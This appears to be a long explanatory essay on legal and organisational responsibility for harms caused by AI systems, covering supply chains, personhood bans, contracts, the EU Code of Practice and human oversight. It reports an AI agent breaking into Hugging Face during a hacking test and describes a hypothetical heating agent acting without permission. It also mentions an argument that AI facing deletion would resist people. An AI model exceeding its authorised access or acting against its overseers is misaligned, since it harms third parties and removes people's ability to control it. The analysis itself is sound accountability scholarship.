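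The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that releasing an unpredictable system is itself a choice. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict whom it will bite or when, but the law still makes the keeper pay for the injuries because tigers are known to be dangerous. A company that releases a learning system usually knows that it can't foresee everything the system will do. It can decide to test for longer, restrict what the system can reach, insure against mistakes or delay the release.

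This reply covers foreseeable kinds of harm. It is weaker when a careful company releases a product that causes a kind of harm no competent expert had imagined. Under the due-diligence test that Bryson and Theodorou propose, the company would probably owe nothing and the victim would bear the loss. The same thing can happen with a new medicine. A legislature can fix this by making the company pay regardless of fault or by setting up a fund, and neither solution requires a false finding that the company was careless.

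Chesterman thinks writers often overstate the gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious and calls it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Part of the problem it describes is practical. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice when companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In many of these cases, the victim cannot show who is responsible, even though somebody is.

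### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, offers a way to find the people responsible, based on how machine learning works. In conventional programming, a person writes the recipe and the computer follows it. In machine learning, a person supplies data and a goal, and the computer works out the recipe. The person may not be able to predict the recipe, but the computer can't learn anything until someone has chosen the goal. This goal is called an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing.

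He argues that this holds for every kind of machine learning. When DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games, the program learned to tunnel through a wall of bricks to score points. Nobody had taught it to do this, but people had decided that it should maximise its score. The makers of language models choose the goal of predicting the next word, and later add human judgements of good answers as a further target. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where the data have no labels, researchers decide what the system should optimise.

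Designers can cause harm that nobody intended through the goal they choose for a system. Hilbert cites an American health-care algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care. Its designers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

The objective is the first of five layers of human choice:

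| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses, according to Hilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | Investors and the developer |
| Training | The data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour | The developer |
| Deployment | Its task, audience, standing instructions and safeguards | The provider and the deployer |
| Instructions | What to request on a particular occasion | The user |
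| Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and act on it | Users and operators |

For each layer, he asks three questions that courts already ask. Can the choice be attributed to this party? Did it cause the harm, and was that kind of harm foreseeable? What share of responsibility should the party bear? The more specifically someone intended the harmful output, the more culpable they are, on the familiar scale from negligence to recklessness, knowledge and purpose.

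Hilbert explains the scale with dice. A manufacturer of dice with the same number on every face knows exactly what a customer will roll, while a manufacturer of fair dice knows only the odds. Suppose damage occurs whenever someone rolls the same number five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is roughly right for one particular number. For any number, it is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 1,296, about 0.08%. If a million customers each roll five times, the manufacturer should expect about 770 cases of damage. It can't name any victim in advance, but it would be absurd for it to call the damage unforeseeable.

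A language model is like a die with a huge number of sides, which the developer weighted through training. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill. But OpenAI knows from it that vulnerable people will use the product every week, so it can't treat a harmful reply to one of them as unforeseeable.

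### One wrong answer, traced through the layers

Hilbert briefly discusses a health chatbot that gives dangerous misinformation in reply to a neutral question, and he attributes parts of that failure to the objective, the training and the deployment. A more detailed, invented case shows what all five layers involve. A pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot built on another company's language model. A father asks it how much of a common medicine he can give his two-year-old daughter. The chatbot confidently names a dose meant for a much older child, and she ends up in hospital.

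The developer trained the model to produce answers that human raters found helpful. If raters preferred a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, the model learned to answer when it should have declined. The developer chose that objective and could have rewarded the model for saying that it didn't know.

The developer also chose the training data and decided what to test. Language models are known to make things up, so the father's lawyer would want to know whether the developer had measured how often the model got children's doses wrong, and what the developer told customers about the result.

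The pharmacy decided to use a general-purpose model to give advice about medicines. It could have made the chatbot copy doses from the approved leaflet, or pass every question about a child to a pharmacist. Much of the responsibility moves to the pharmacy if the developer's contract warned against medical use, and back to the developer if it had advertised the model as suitable for medical advice.

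The father asked the chatbot an ordinary question, so his share of the responsibility is close to zero. It would be larger if he had spent ten minutes tricking the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards.

The duty of continuing care covers what happened before and after his question. Suppose two other parents had complained about wrong doses in the previous month, and the pharmacy had left the chatbot running and never told the developer. By then the pharmacy knew about the danger, which puts it higher on the scale of culpability than it was on launch day. Hilbert's table assigns this duty to users and operators, but elsewhere he says that developers who release products to learn from their use owe a strong duty of care afterwards. The second reading is better, because otherwise a developer could ignore the complaints once it had sold the model.

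Hilbert says courts should divide responsibility according to how much each party's choices shaped the harm. If they can't separate the contributions, he says, they can hold each party liable for the full damages. He admits that dividing responsibility is difficult when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, another adapts it and another deploys it. For such cases, he suggests borrowing from schemes like the American vaccine fund. Roughly 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements, in which the government pays without deciding whether a vaccine caused the injury.

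The layers are best understood as a list of people to question. Tracing every output back to some human choice proves little, since the same can be done for every car crash, and a reasonable choice can still contribute to a disaster. Hilbert also has a stake in the issue, having given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. But the list does counter the claim that there is nobody to question. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking ability. Nobody had told it to attack that company, but as Hilbert points out, people had switched off its safety controls and given it the goal of scoring well on the test.

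Hilbert says that the chain of human choices would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not derive from any earlier human goal, and that no existing system can do this. When one AI model scores another's outputs during training, he argues, the chain becomes longer, but somebody still set up the scoring. Long chains will be harder to trace in practice, particularly when AI agents direct other agents.

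### Electronic persons

The rival proposal would let victims sue the AI system itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution created no law, and according to Bryson the Commission soon dismissed the idea.

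The law could have made a machine an "electronic person". A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and legislatures have granted this status widely. Chesterman mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. He notes that personhood can come with few rights or many, so an electronic person would not need a vote. The idea is attractive because a victim would have an obvious defendant and would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault.

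Bryson opposed legal personhood for AI in a 2017 article with two law professors, Tom Grant and Mihailis Diamantis. They accepted that some people might find benefits in AI that deserved this status, but argued that companies and individuals would offload their responsibilities onto it, and that this harm would far outweigh the benefits. In a later paper, she calls driverless cars with legal personhood "shell companies on wheels" and asks why, when a company replaces all its staff in part of its business, anyone would reward it by capping its legal and tax liabilities at what it costs to set up an artificial person.

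Suppose a delivery firm registers each of its 500 robots as an electronic person and puts €20,000 into an account for each. One robot runs into a cyclist, whose injuries cost €600,000. If the robot alone is liable, her compensation is capped at €20,000. Under ordinary law, she could pursue the firm for the whole amount. Registering the robot therefore saves the firm €580,000 and gives it less reason to fix the robots' brakes.

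A legislature could require every robot to carry insurance for large claims. That would pay the cyclist, but it could require the firm to buy the same insurance without making the robot a person. Chesterman says that if payments came from a central fund, personhood would be a mere formality. He makes a similar point about contracts. Trading algorithms already make agreements with one another for banks and investors, and courts can deal with the mistakes without creating a new kind of person.

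When people abuse a company, courts can "pierce the veil", which means that they ignore the company's separate legal status and make the people behind it pay. They do so sparingly, and they would have few precedents to follow for a new kind of legal person. In the 1980s, a group of states used the International Tin Council, which had its own legal personality, to prop up the price of tin. The price collapsed and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but Britain's highest court held that they could not recover the money from the states because they had dealt with the Council.

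Like Bhargava and Velasquez, Chesterman points out that a company is made up of people and an AI system is not, so a fine on an electronic person may not reach anyone who can change its conduct. He concludes that responsibility should stay with users, owners and manufacturers for the foreseeable future. He accepts that a machine might one day deserve recognition for its own sake, but that argument would not depend on finding someone to hold liable.

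### Newer arguments for personhood

More recent defenders of AI rights no longer base their case on the need for someone to sue. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that humans would be safer if highly capable AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. If such a system's goals conflict with people's, and they can delete it whenever they like, it has little to lose by resisting them. Property and reliable contracts would give it a reason to cooperate. This challenges the weakest part of the argument from dissuasion, because an AI system with stable goals could respond to gains and losses whether or not it felt anything.

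Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more modest proposal in 2025. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, giving an AI system only those that solve a practical problem. For example, if an agent with no identifiable owner makes contracts, the other party would benefit from having something a court could sanction, whether or not anyone believed the agent was conscious.

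Both proposals depend on whether the machine is liable in addition to people or instead of them. If victims could collect money from an agent's account while its developer and deployer remained fully liable for the rest, the account wouldn't shield those companies from liability. But a company would have a strong reason to lobby for a version in which the agent's account was the only money available to victims. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of research on American bills about AI personhood, notes that property rights could also harm safety by letting AI systems legally accumulate resources and power, but takes no firm position on whether the benefits would be greater.

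### State laws against AI personhood

Four American states have banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's Senate passed its ban 26–6 and its House 93–2 (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and the governor signed it (AI Law Wiki, *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the Tennessee bill as pending in late June, but AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* includes it among the four enacted laws.

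Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood since 2022. Four states have a ban in force. Oklahoma is not one of them, though its House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the older laws in Idaho and Utah also rule out personhood for animals, nature and inanimate objects, and that they bind courts and agencies as well as lawmakers. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin concentrate on AI. They would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

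The sponsors of these laws have several motives, including religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable. Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's ban, said in Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) that protecting the rights of human beings mattered more than other partisan disputes. Bryson's argument supports the part of these laws that stops a company from naming its product as the responsible party. It does not support a declaration about consciousness. A legislature cannot settle that question by voting, and accountability does not depend on it, just as a thermostat's maker is responsible for the product without any law on whether thermostats are conscious.

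A later legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it complains that these laws close the question permanently. A more practical weakness is that a ban on AI personhood may not stop someone from using a company to get the same result. Chesterman describes Shawn Bayern's argument that loopholes in American business law would let a person set up a limited liability company, put an AI system in charge and resign, leaving the company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this takes a tortured reading of the law. If it worked, the legal person would be the company, and a statute that denied personhood only to the software might not apply.

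The bans also change little for the cyclist and the delivery firm. She can't sue the robot, but she couldn't before the bans either. To collect her €600,000, she still has to establish whether the firm, the robot's manufacturer or the developer of its software owes it to her.

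## Deciding which people answer

The companies behind the cyclist's accident could have settled that question before the robot went on the road. Agreement is easier before a release, when there is no injury to argue about and each company has a reason to get the others' duties in writing. After an accident, lawyers advise each company to admit nothing. An organisation that plans to release an AI product should therefore list everyone who contributes to it and agree with them who will answer for which failures.

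### Mapping the chain

An AI product may start with a data supplier, which collects or labels examples, and a developer, which trains the model. A seller then puts the product on the market under its own name, a deployer gives it a task and access to accounts or equipment, and a user makes requests.

Deciding who should answer is simpler when one company both builds and runs the AI. OpenAI did both with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did not have to choose among several companies when it sued in September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach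 was serious.

Deciding who should answer is harder when more firms are involved. Suppose one firm develops an AI agent that can operate equipment in buildings. A second firm sells it under its own brand and connects it to heating systems. A letting agency runs it in 300 flats and tells it to reduce energy bills. One night in January, the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water does €40,000 of damage to the flat below, whose owner has no contract with any of the three firms.

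A useful map would record what each firm supplied, what it can change after release, what it can observe, and whom it must tell when something goes wrong. In this case, each firm knew something that made the flood more predictable, but none knew all of it. The developer could update the agent but did not know about these flats. The seller knew which controls the agent could reach, but not how the developer had trained it. The letting agency knew that the flat was empty, but not that an update the week before had made the agent less likely to ask permission before acting.

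When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four levels at which she found it. First, nobody in a software company makes every decision. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts of the program. Third, the program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware, or where the hardware and the code meet. All four could matter in the case of the flooded flat, where a lawyer might blame the valve as easily as the agent.

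Machine learning increases the number of people involved in making a product, because developers often start from a model that someone else has trained. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these layers of development as a solvable technical problem.

### What each company can see

The software companies Nissenbaum described assembled a finished product before they sold it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that this is often no longer true. Many companies now rent AI as an online service, so each supplier keeps running its own component while the product is in use. Even a home thermostat may rely on data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other organisations own.

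The "accountability horizon" is the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. The companies involved can also vary from one use of a product to the next. A camera system that detects a face may send the image to a separate company's recognition service, which may trigger an alert from a third company, but none of this happens if no face appears. A map of the chain made before release therefore needs a date, and someone has to check it again whenever a supplier or a model changes.

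Several companies in a chain may each add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user never sees, to the same language model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only the instructions it wrote. If the model starts to treat some group of people unfairly, a company can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination. In the heating example, the developer might have told the agent not to ask users needless questions, and the seller might have told it to save as much energy as possible, neither of which looks dangerous alone.

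*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers often don't share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons. Researchers also have limited information about AI supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about which organisations depend on which others as relatively underdeveloped, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that the chains vary too much in structure for one standard map to fit them all.

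Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible", because often no company knows enough about both how the model was made and how people will use it. That may be right for a general-purpose model with thousands of unknown customers, but it seems too pessimistic for a heating agent, whose seller can ask the developer what changes between versions and ask the letting agency what kinds of building it manages. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could borrow the "know your customer" checks that banks make, although these reveal only a step or two of the chain. A regulator with the power to question every company could still trace the chain from one company to the next, if each one had kept a record of its suppliers and customers.

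### Four rules for choosing

A complete map of who took part does not determine who should answer. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Cooper and colleagues favour a similar rule for harms with many contributors, under which the party best placed to prevent the harm pays without proof of fault. Responsibility could also fall on whoever controls updates, whoever profits, or whoever the injured person can find.

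In the heating example, the seller could have added a rule that no flat may fall below 8°C. Suppose this would have had a one-time cost of €5,000 for all its customers combined. The letting agency could have paid someone €30,000 a year to check its empty flats every day. The developer would have had to teach its model about frozen pipes and every comparable hazard in every kind of building, which would have cost far more.

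The money is split differently. Suppose the agent saves the letting agency €30 per flat each month. The agency pays the seller €8 of this, and the seller passes €2 to the developer, so the agency keeps €22, the seller €6 and the developer €2.

| Rule | Who answers for the flood | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Seller | A single €5,000 change would have protected every building |
| Control of updates | Developer | It made the agent readier to act without asking, and nobody else could undo that |
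| Profit | Letting agency or developer | The agency gains most from each flat, but the developer may earn more across all its customers |
| Ease of finding | Letting agency | Its name is on the sign outside the building |

Profit is the weakest of these rules. The result depends on how someone calculates profit, and a firm can earn a lot from a product without having had any influence over the fault. Profit is mainly useful for showing who can afford insurance. Control of updates is a better guide, because a firm that can change a product overnight can also stop a fault from recurring. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers commonly reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at any time, so they can't easily claim that they lost control of it when they sold it.

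The cheapest-prevention rule gives firms the best incentives, but it can be the hardest for a victim to use. The neighbour doesn't know how much it costs to program a temperature limit, and the firms that do know each have a reason to exaggerate how hard prevention would have been.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the firms treat whom the neighbour can claim from and who finally bears the cost as separate questions. She should be able to claim from the letting agency, which she can find, without waiting for the firms to agree on their shares. The agency can then recover money from the seller, and the seller from the developer, according to what each contributed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. If that came to 60% for the seller, 30% for the developer and 10% for the letting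 agency, they would pay €24,000, €12,000 and €4,000.

Under this arrangement, the letting agency bears the risk of the supplier going bankrupt, instead of the neighbour. That is hard on a small business, but the agency, unlike the neighbour, chose the supplier and could have asked whether it was insured.

According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Cobbe and colleagues' article shows that there is often no single entity that people can legitimately hold accountable for an algorithm's output. This is a reason to hold several firms accountable for different things rather than excuse them all.

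If a law makes the wrong firm responsible, the firm that could have prevented the harm can be left with no duty. Cobbe and colleagues criticized the draft of the EU's AI Act for this in 2023. Under the draft, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could have become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested the model. The customer could not have complied, and the provider would have had no obligation. The final Act requires the original provider to cooperate and share information in many such cases. The debate has continued, partly because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for a directive on AI liability. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the argument, including over harm a system causes during testing, before it is sold.

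### Openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. They cannot withdraw or update the downloaded copies, and usually do not know who has them.

If the seller had built its heating agent on such a model, the seller would control the updates, earn the money, and still be able to add the temperature limit most cheaply. The developer might have earned nothing. Three of the four rules would therefore make the seller answer. Under the fourth, the letting agency would still answer, because the neighbour could find it.

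The developer would still have to answer for some things, because certain precautions, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, are possible only before release. Nobody can recall the model afterwards. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the creator of a pre-trained model may be partly to blame for a harm if it did not make clear what the model was for. A fair division would hold the developer responsible for what it knew, tested and published at release, and anyone who adapts the model responsible for the effects of their changes.

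If developers had to pay for harm from every later use of their models, a small research group would have a strong reason to publish nothing. But if they were liable for none of it, a large company could give away a model that it would not dare to sell. Dividing liability between the developer and the person who adapted the model fails when that person is anonymous or bankrupt, because the injured person can then seek compensation only from the developer, who may have done nothing wrong.

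### Contracts that move the burden

Firms often settle by contract who is responsible, and the larger firm usually writes the contract. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" when the AI makes a mistake. The article doesn't name the provider, so a customer would need to check its own supplier's terms.

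Anthropic's published terms include such clauses, though the wording is different. Its general terms make users responsible for everything they submit and for all "Actions", and users promise that the actions they direct its Claude models to take will not break the law. The *K12 Terms*, for schools, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to warn its users to check factual claims. The *Service Specific Terms* say that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud marketplaces through which some customers buy its services. Together, the three documents shift responsibility from the developer to the customer and the marketplace.

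"Responsible" and "solely responsible" can have different effects. A letting agency that accepts responsibility for its instructions may still argue that the developer is responsible for a bad update. If it has agreed to be solely responsible, it has probably given up that argument against the developer. It may also have promised an indemnity, so it would have to reimburse the developer if the neighbour sued the developer and won. Courts do not enforce every such clause. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

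None of this binds regulators or the neighbour, who signed nothing. She keeps whatever claim the law gives her against the developer, the seller and the agency. Cobbe and colleagues describe AI providers whose service agreements call them data processors, a role with few duties under European data protection law, even when they use customers' data for their own purposes. The EU's highest court has consistently held that who actually controls the data matters more than what a contract calls the parties, but this helps only if someone brings a case or opens an investigation.

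A deployer also cannot blame the machine in place of the missing supplier. Dickinson Wright explains that American agency law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the letting agency could not claim that its software had acted on its own. The supplier may also be liable for what its software does in a customer's hands. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that a company selling hiring software was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination.

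A clause can still hurt outsiders indirectly. If the letting agency has agreed to pay for everything but has only €15,000 and no insurance, the neighbour will have to pursue a more distant firm for the remaining €25,000. The developer also has less reason to test its updates, because the agency's promise protects it from many smaller claims. A better contract would make the agency answer for the instructions and access it gives the agent, and the developer answer for the agent's behaviour and for any later changes the developer makes.

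American legislators may make one-sided contract clauses less valuable. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Dickinson Wright, it would expose both developers and deployers to lawsuits and prosecution for hacking by their agents. The bill has not become law, but if it did, a private contract could not transfer a criminal penalty from one company to another.

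### Naming people inside the developer

After a firm accepts responsibility, someone inside it still has to fulfil that responsibility. Kroll suggests that large technical projects could avoid the kind of confusion that followed the Ariane 5 explosion by making leaders explicitly responsible, which would give those leaders a reason to look for failures across the whole organisation.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies this idea to the developers of the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company manages "systemic risk", meaning the risk of harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in October, interprets the commitment and offers a checklist for it. Measure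 8.1 requires the company to assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | The work | Who might hold it under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check what they do | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product |
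| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal or external auditors |

The separation between the second and third rows matters because a head of product gains from an early launch, and a person who depends on the same launch would be a poor check. The board also needs someone other than the risk officer to tell it whether the risk officer's work is good.

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns the company's culture, including whether those people take a balanced approach to risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories must also protect whistleblowers. The company must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against these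 developers, can then compare that description with what happened.

The developer of the heating agent could use the same division, even though a flooded flat is not a systemic risk. The head of product would answer for the decision to make the agent ask fewer questions. The risk officer would answer for failing to notice that nobody had tested the change on building controls. The auditors would answer for telling the board that the testing process was sound. If they had said it wasn't, the board committee would answer for ignoring them.

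People in the four roles can also end up blaming one another. The European Commission concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it thinks this measure needs the most clarification, and its report combines legal interpretation with practices from other safety-critical industries. A sensible reading is that the owner answers first for the decision and everyone else answers for their own checking. The Code does not make any of them personally liable to a victim; that would require other laws.

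### The moral crumple zone

Organisations that use AI products often assign responsibility by appointing a person to oversee them. Developers increasingly require their customers to do this. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that from 12 November 2026 Anthropic's usage policy requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the person overseeing these decisions must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. This is a good requirement, but a person may have the authority formally and still be unable to use it.

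In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how a person who had little control over a failure can take the blame for it, which protects the technical system and the company behind it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and now they had to do it with confusing instruments. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. He made a serious mistake, but the automation had also taken away most of the practice he needed and then returned control to him when the aircraft was especially hard to fly.

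### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot prosecute anyone, published its report in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was roughly 110 metres away. The system classified her first as one thing and then another, including a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted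 for people who cross a road away from a marked crossing.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its automated system was driving.

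Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the journey looking away from the road. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. They named her distraction as the probable cause.

The investigators also found that Uber had assessed its risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Some months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The investigators also cited the fact that Herzberg had crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had supervised the testing of automated cars too loosely.

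Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and no executive or engineer faced any. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

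Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear duty to watch the road, so she was more than a convenient scapegoat. But Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching, and seldom reviewed the recordings that would have shown it. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each car again. By the cheapest-prevention rule, the company was at least as responsible as its operator.

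### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the outcome in Tempe fits a wider pattern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient on faulty automation, and suggest setting safety standards for such cars by law instead of leaving them to court cases.

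Participants read only a short story, so their judgments may differ from those of a jury that hears weeks of evidence. Accountability also depends on whether people blame the manufacturer, which is not the same as blaming "the car". Even so, a manufacturer's lawyer would want to be able to point to a distracted driver.

Later experiments show that a machine can also change what people expect of the human using it. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared warning systems in cars. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the warning system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, although they described both systems as mere tools. The AI label alone may therefore lead people to assign somewhat less responsibility to humans.

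In medicine, the effect can be the opposite. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had spotted the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. A hospital that buys such a system may therefore increase its radiologists' exposure to lawsuits. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so a hospital that records its system's false alarm rate can help its staff get a fairer hearing in court.

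These studies measure how people assign blame after a disaster, while Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines whether human oversight prevents one. Green surveyed 41 policies and compared their requirements with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. The policies also give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to catch the errors.

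Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before a public body approves it. This shifts the burden from the clerk who uses the system to the officials who chose it. The process would be slow for minor uses, such as sorting post, but the delay seems worthwhile for decisions about benefits or bail. Robodebt shows the harm that can result when officials skip this process.

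### Can the overseer stop it?

AI agents make oversight harder still. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, addressed a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents (METR, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he warned that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

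Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the same hearing, expects the distance to grow. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he says people are now like managers with AI employees. If companies automate AI research, he says, people will be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and will depend on explanations that AI systems write for them. This is a forecast, and Kokotajlo's forecasts are more alarming than most, but Painter was describing what companies already do.

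A company should therefore check whether a person has the time, information and power to stop an AI system before naming them as its overseer. An employee of the letting agency might have to approve every change the heating agent makes. If the agent makes 40 changes a day in each of 300 flats, the employee has 12,000 changes to approve, which leaves 2.1 seconds for each in a seven-hour day.

She may also lack information. If her screen shows that the agent has turned off a radiator, but not that the flat is empty or that the forecast is for −10°C, she has no reason to object. She may also lack power, perhaps because only the seller can disconnect the agent and the seller's support line closes at six. Or she may be able to disconnect it herself, but her manager has told her that the last person who did so cost the agency a month's savings.

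The agency could redesign the job so that the agent changes ordinary settings freely but needs her approval to let any flat fall below 8°C. If that happened ten times a day, she would have up to 42 minutes for each request. Her screen could show the forecast and whether anyone lived in the flat, and she could have a switch to return every flat to a safe temperature without asking anyone's permission. The agency should then test the arrangement by adding a few dangerous test requests and counting how many she catches. If she catches nearly all of them and later approves a real one without looking, it is fair to ask her to explain herself. If she never had the time, the information or the power, the manager who gave her the job should answer instead.

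## Building a product that stays within stated limits

The letting agency's employee can oversee the heating agent only if it needs her approval before letting a flat fall below 8°C. Someone has to build that rule into the product, and the seller has to state it, as a lift's installer states a maximum load. The seller then has to explain any flat that falls below 8°C without approval. If it had promised only that the agent heats buildings "intelligently", it could argue after a flood that leaving an empty flat at 2°C was an intelligent saving. A stated limit also protects the seller, because if the agency's staff approved 2°C and the pipes froze, the seller can point to the approval.

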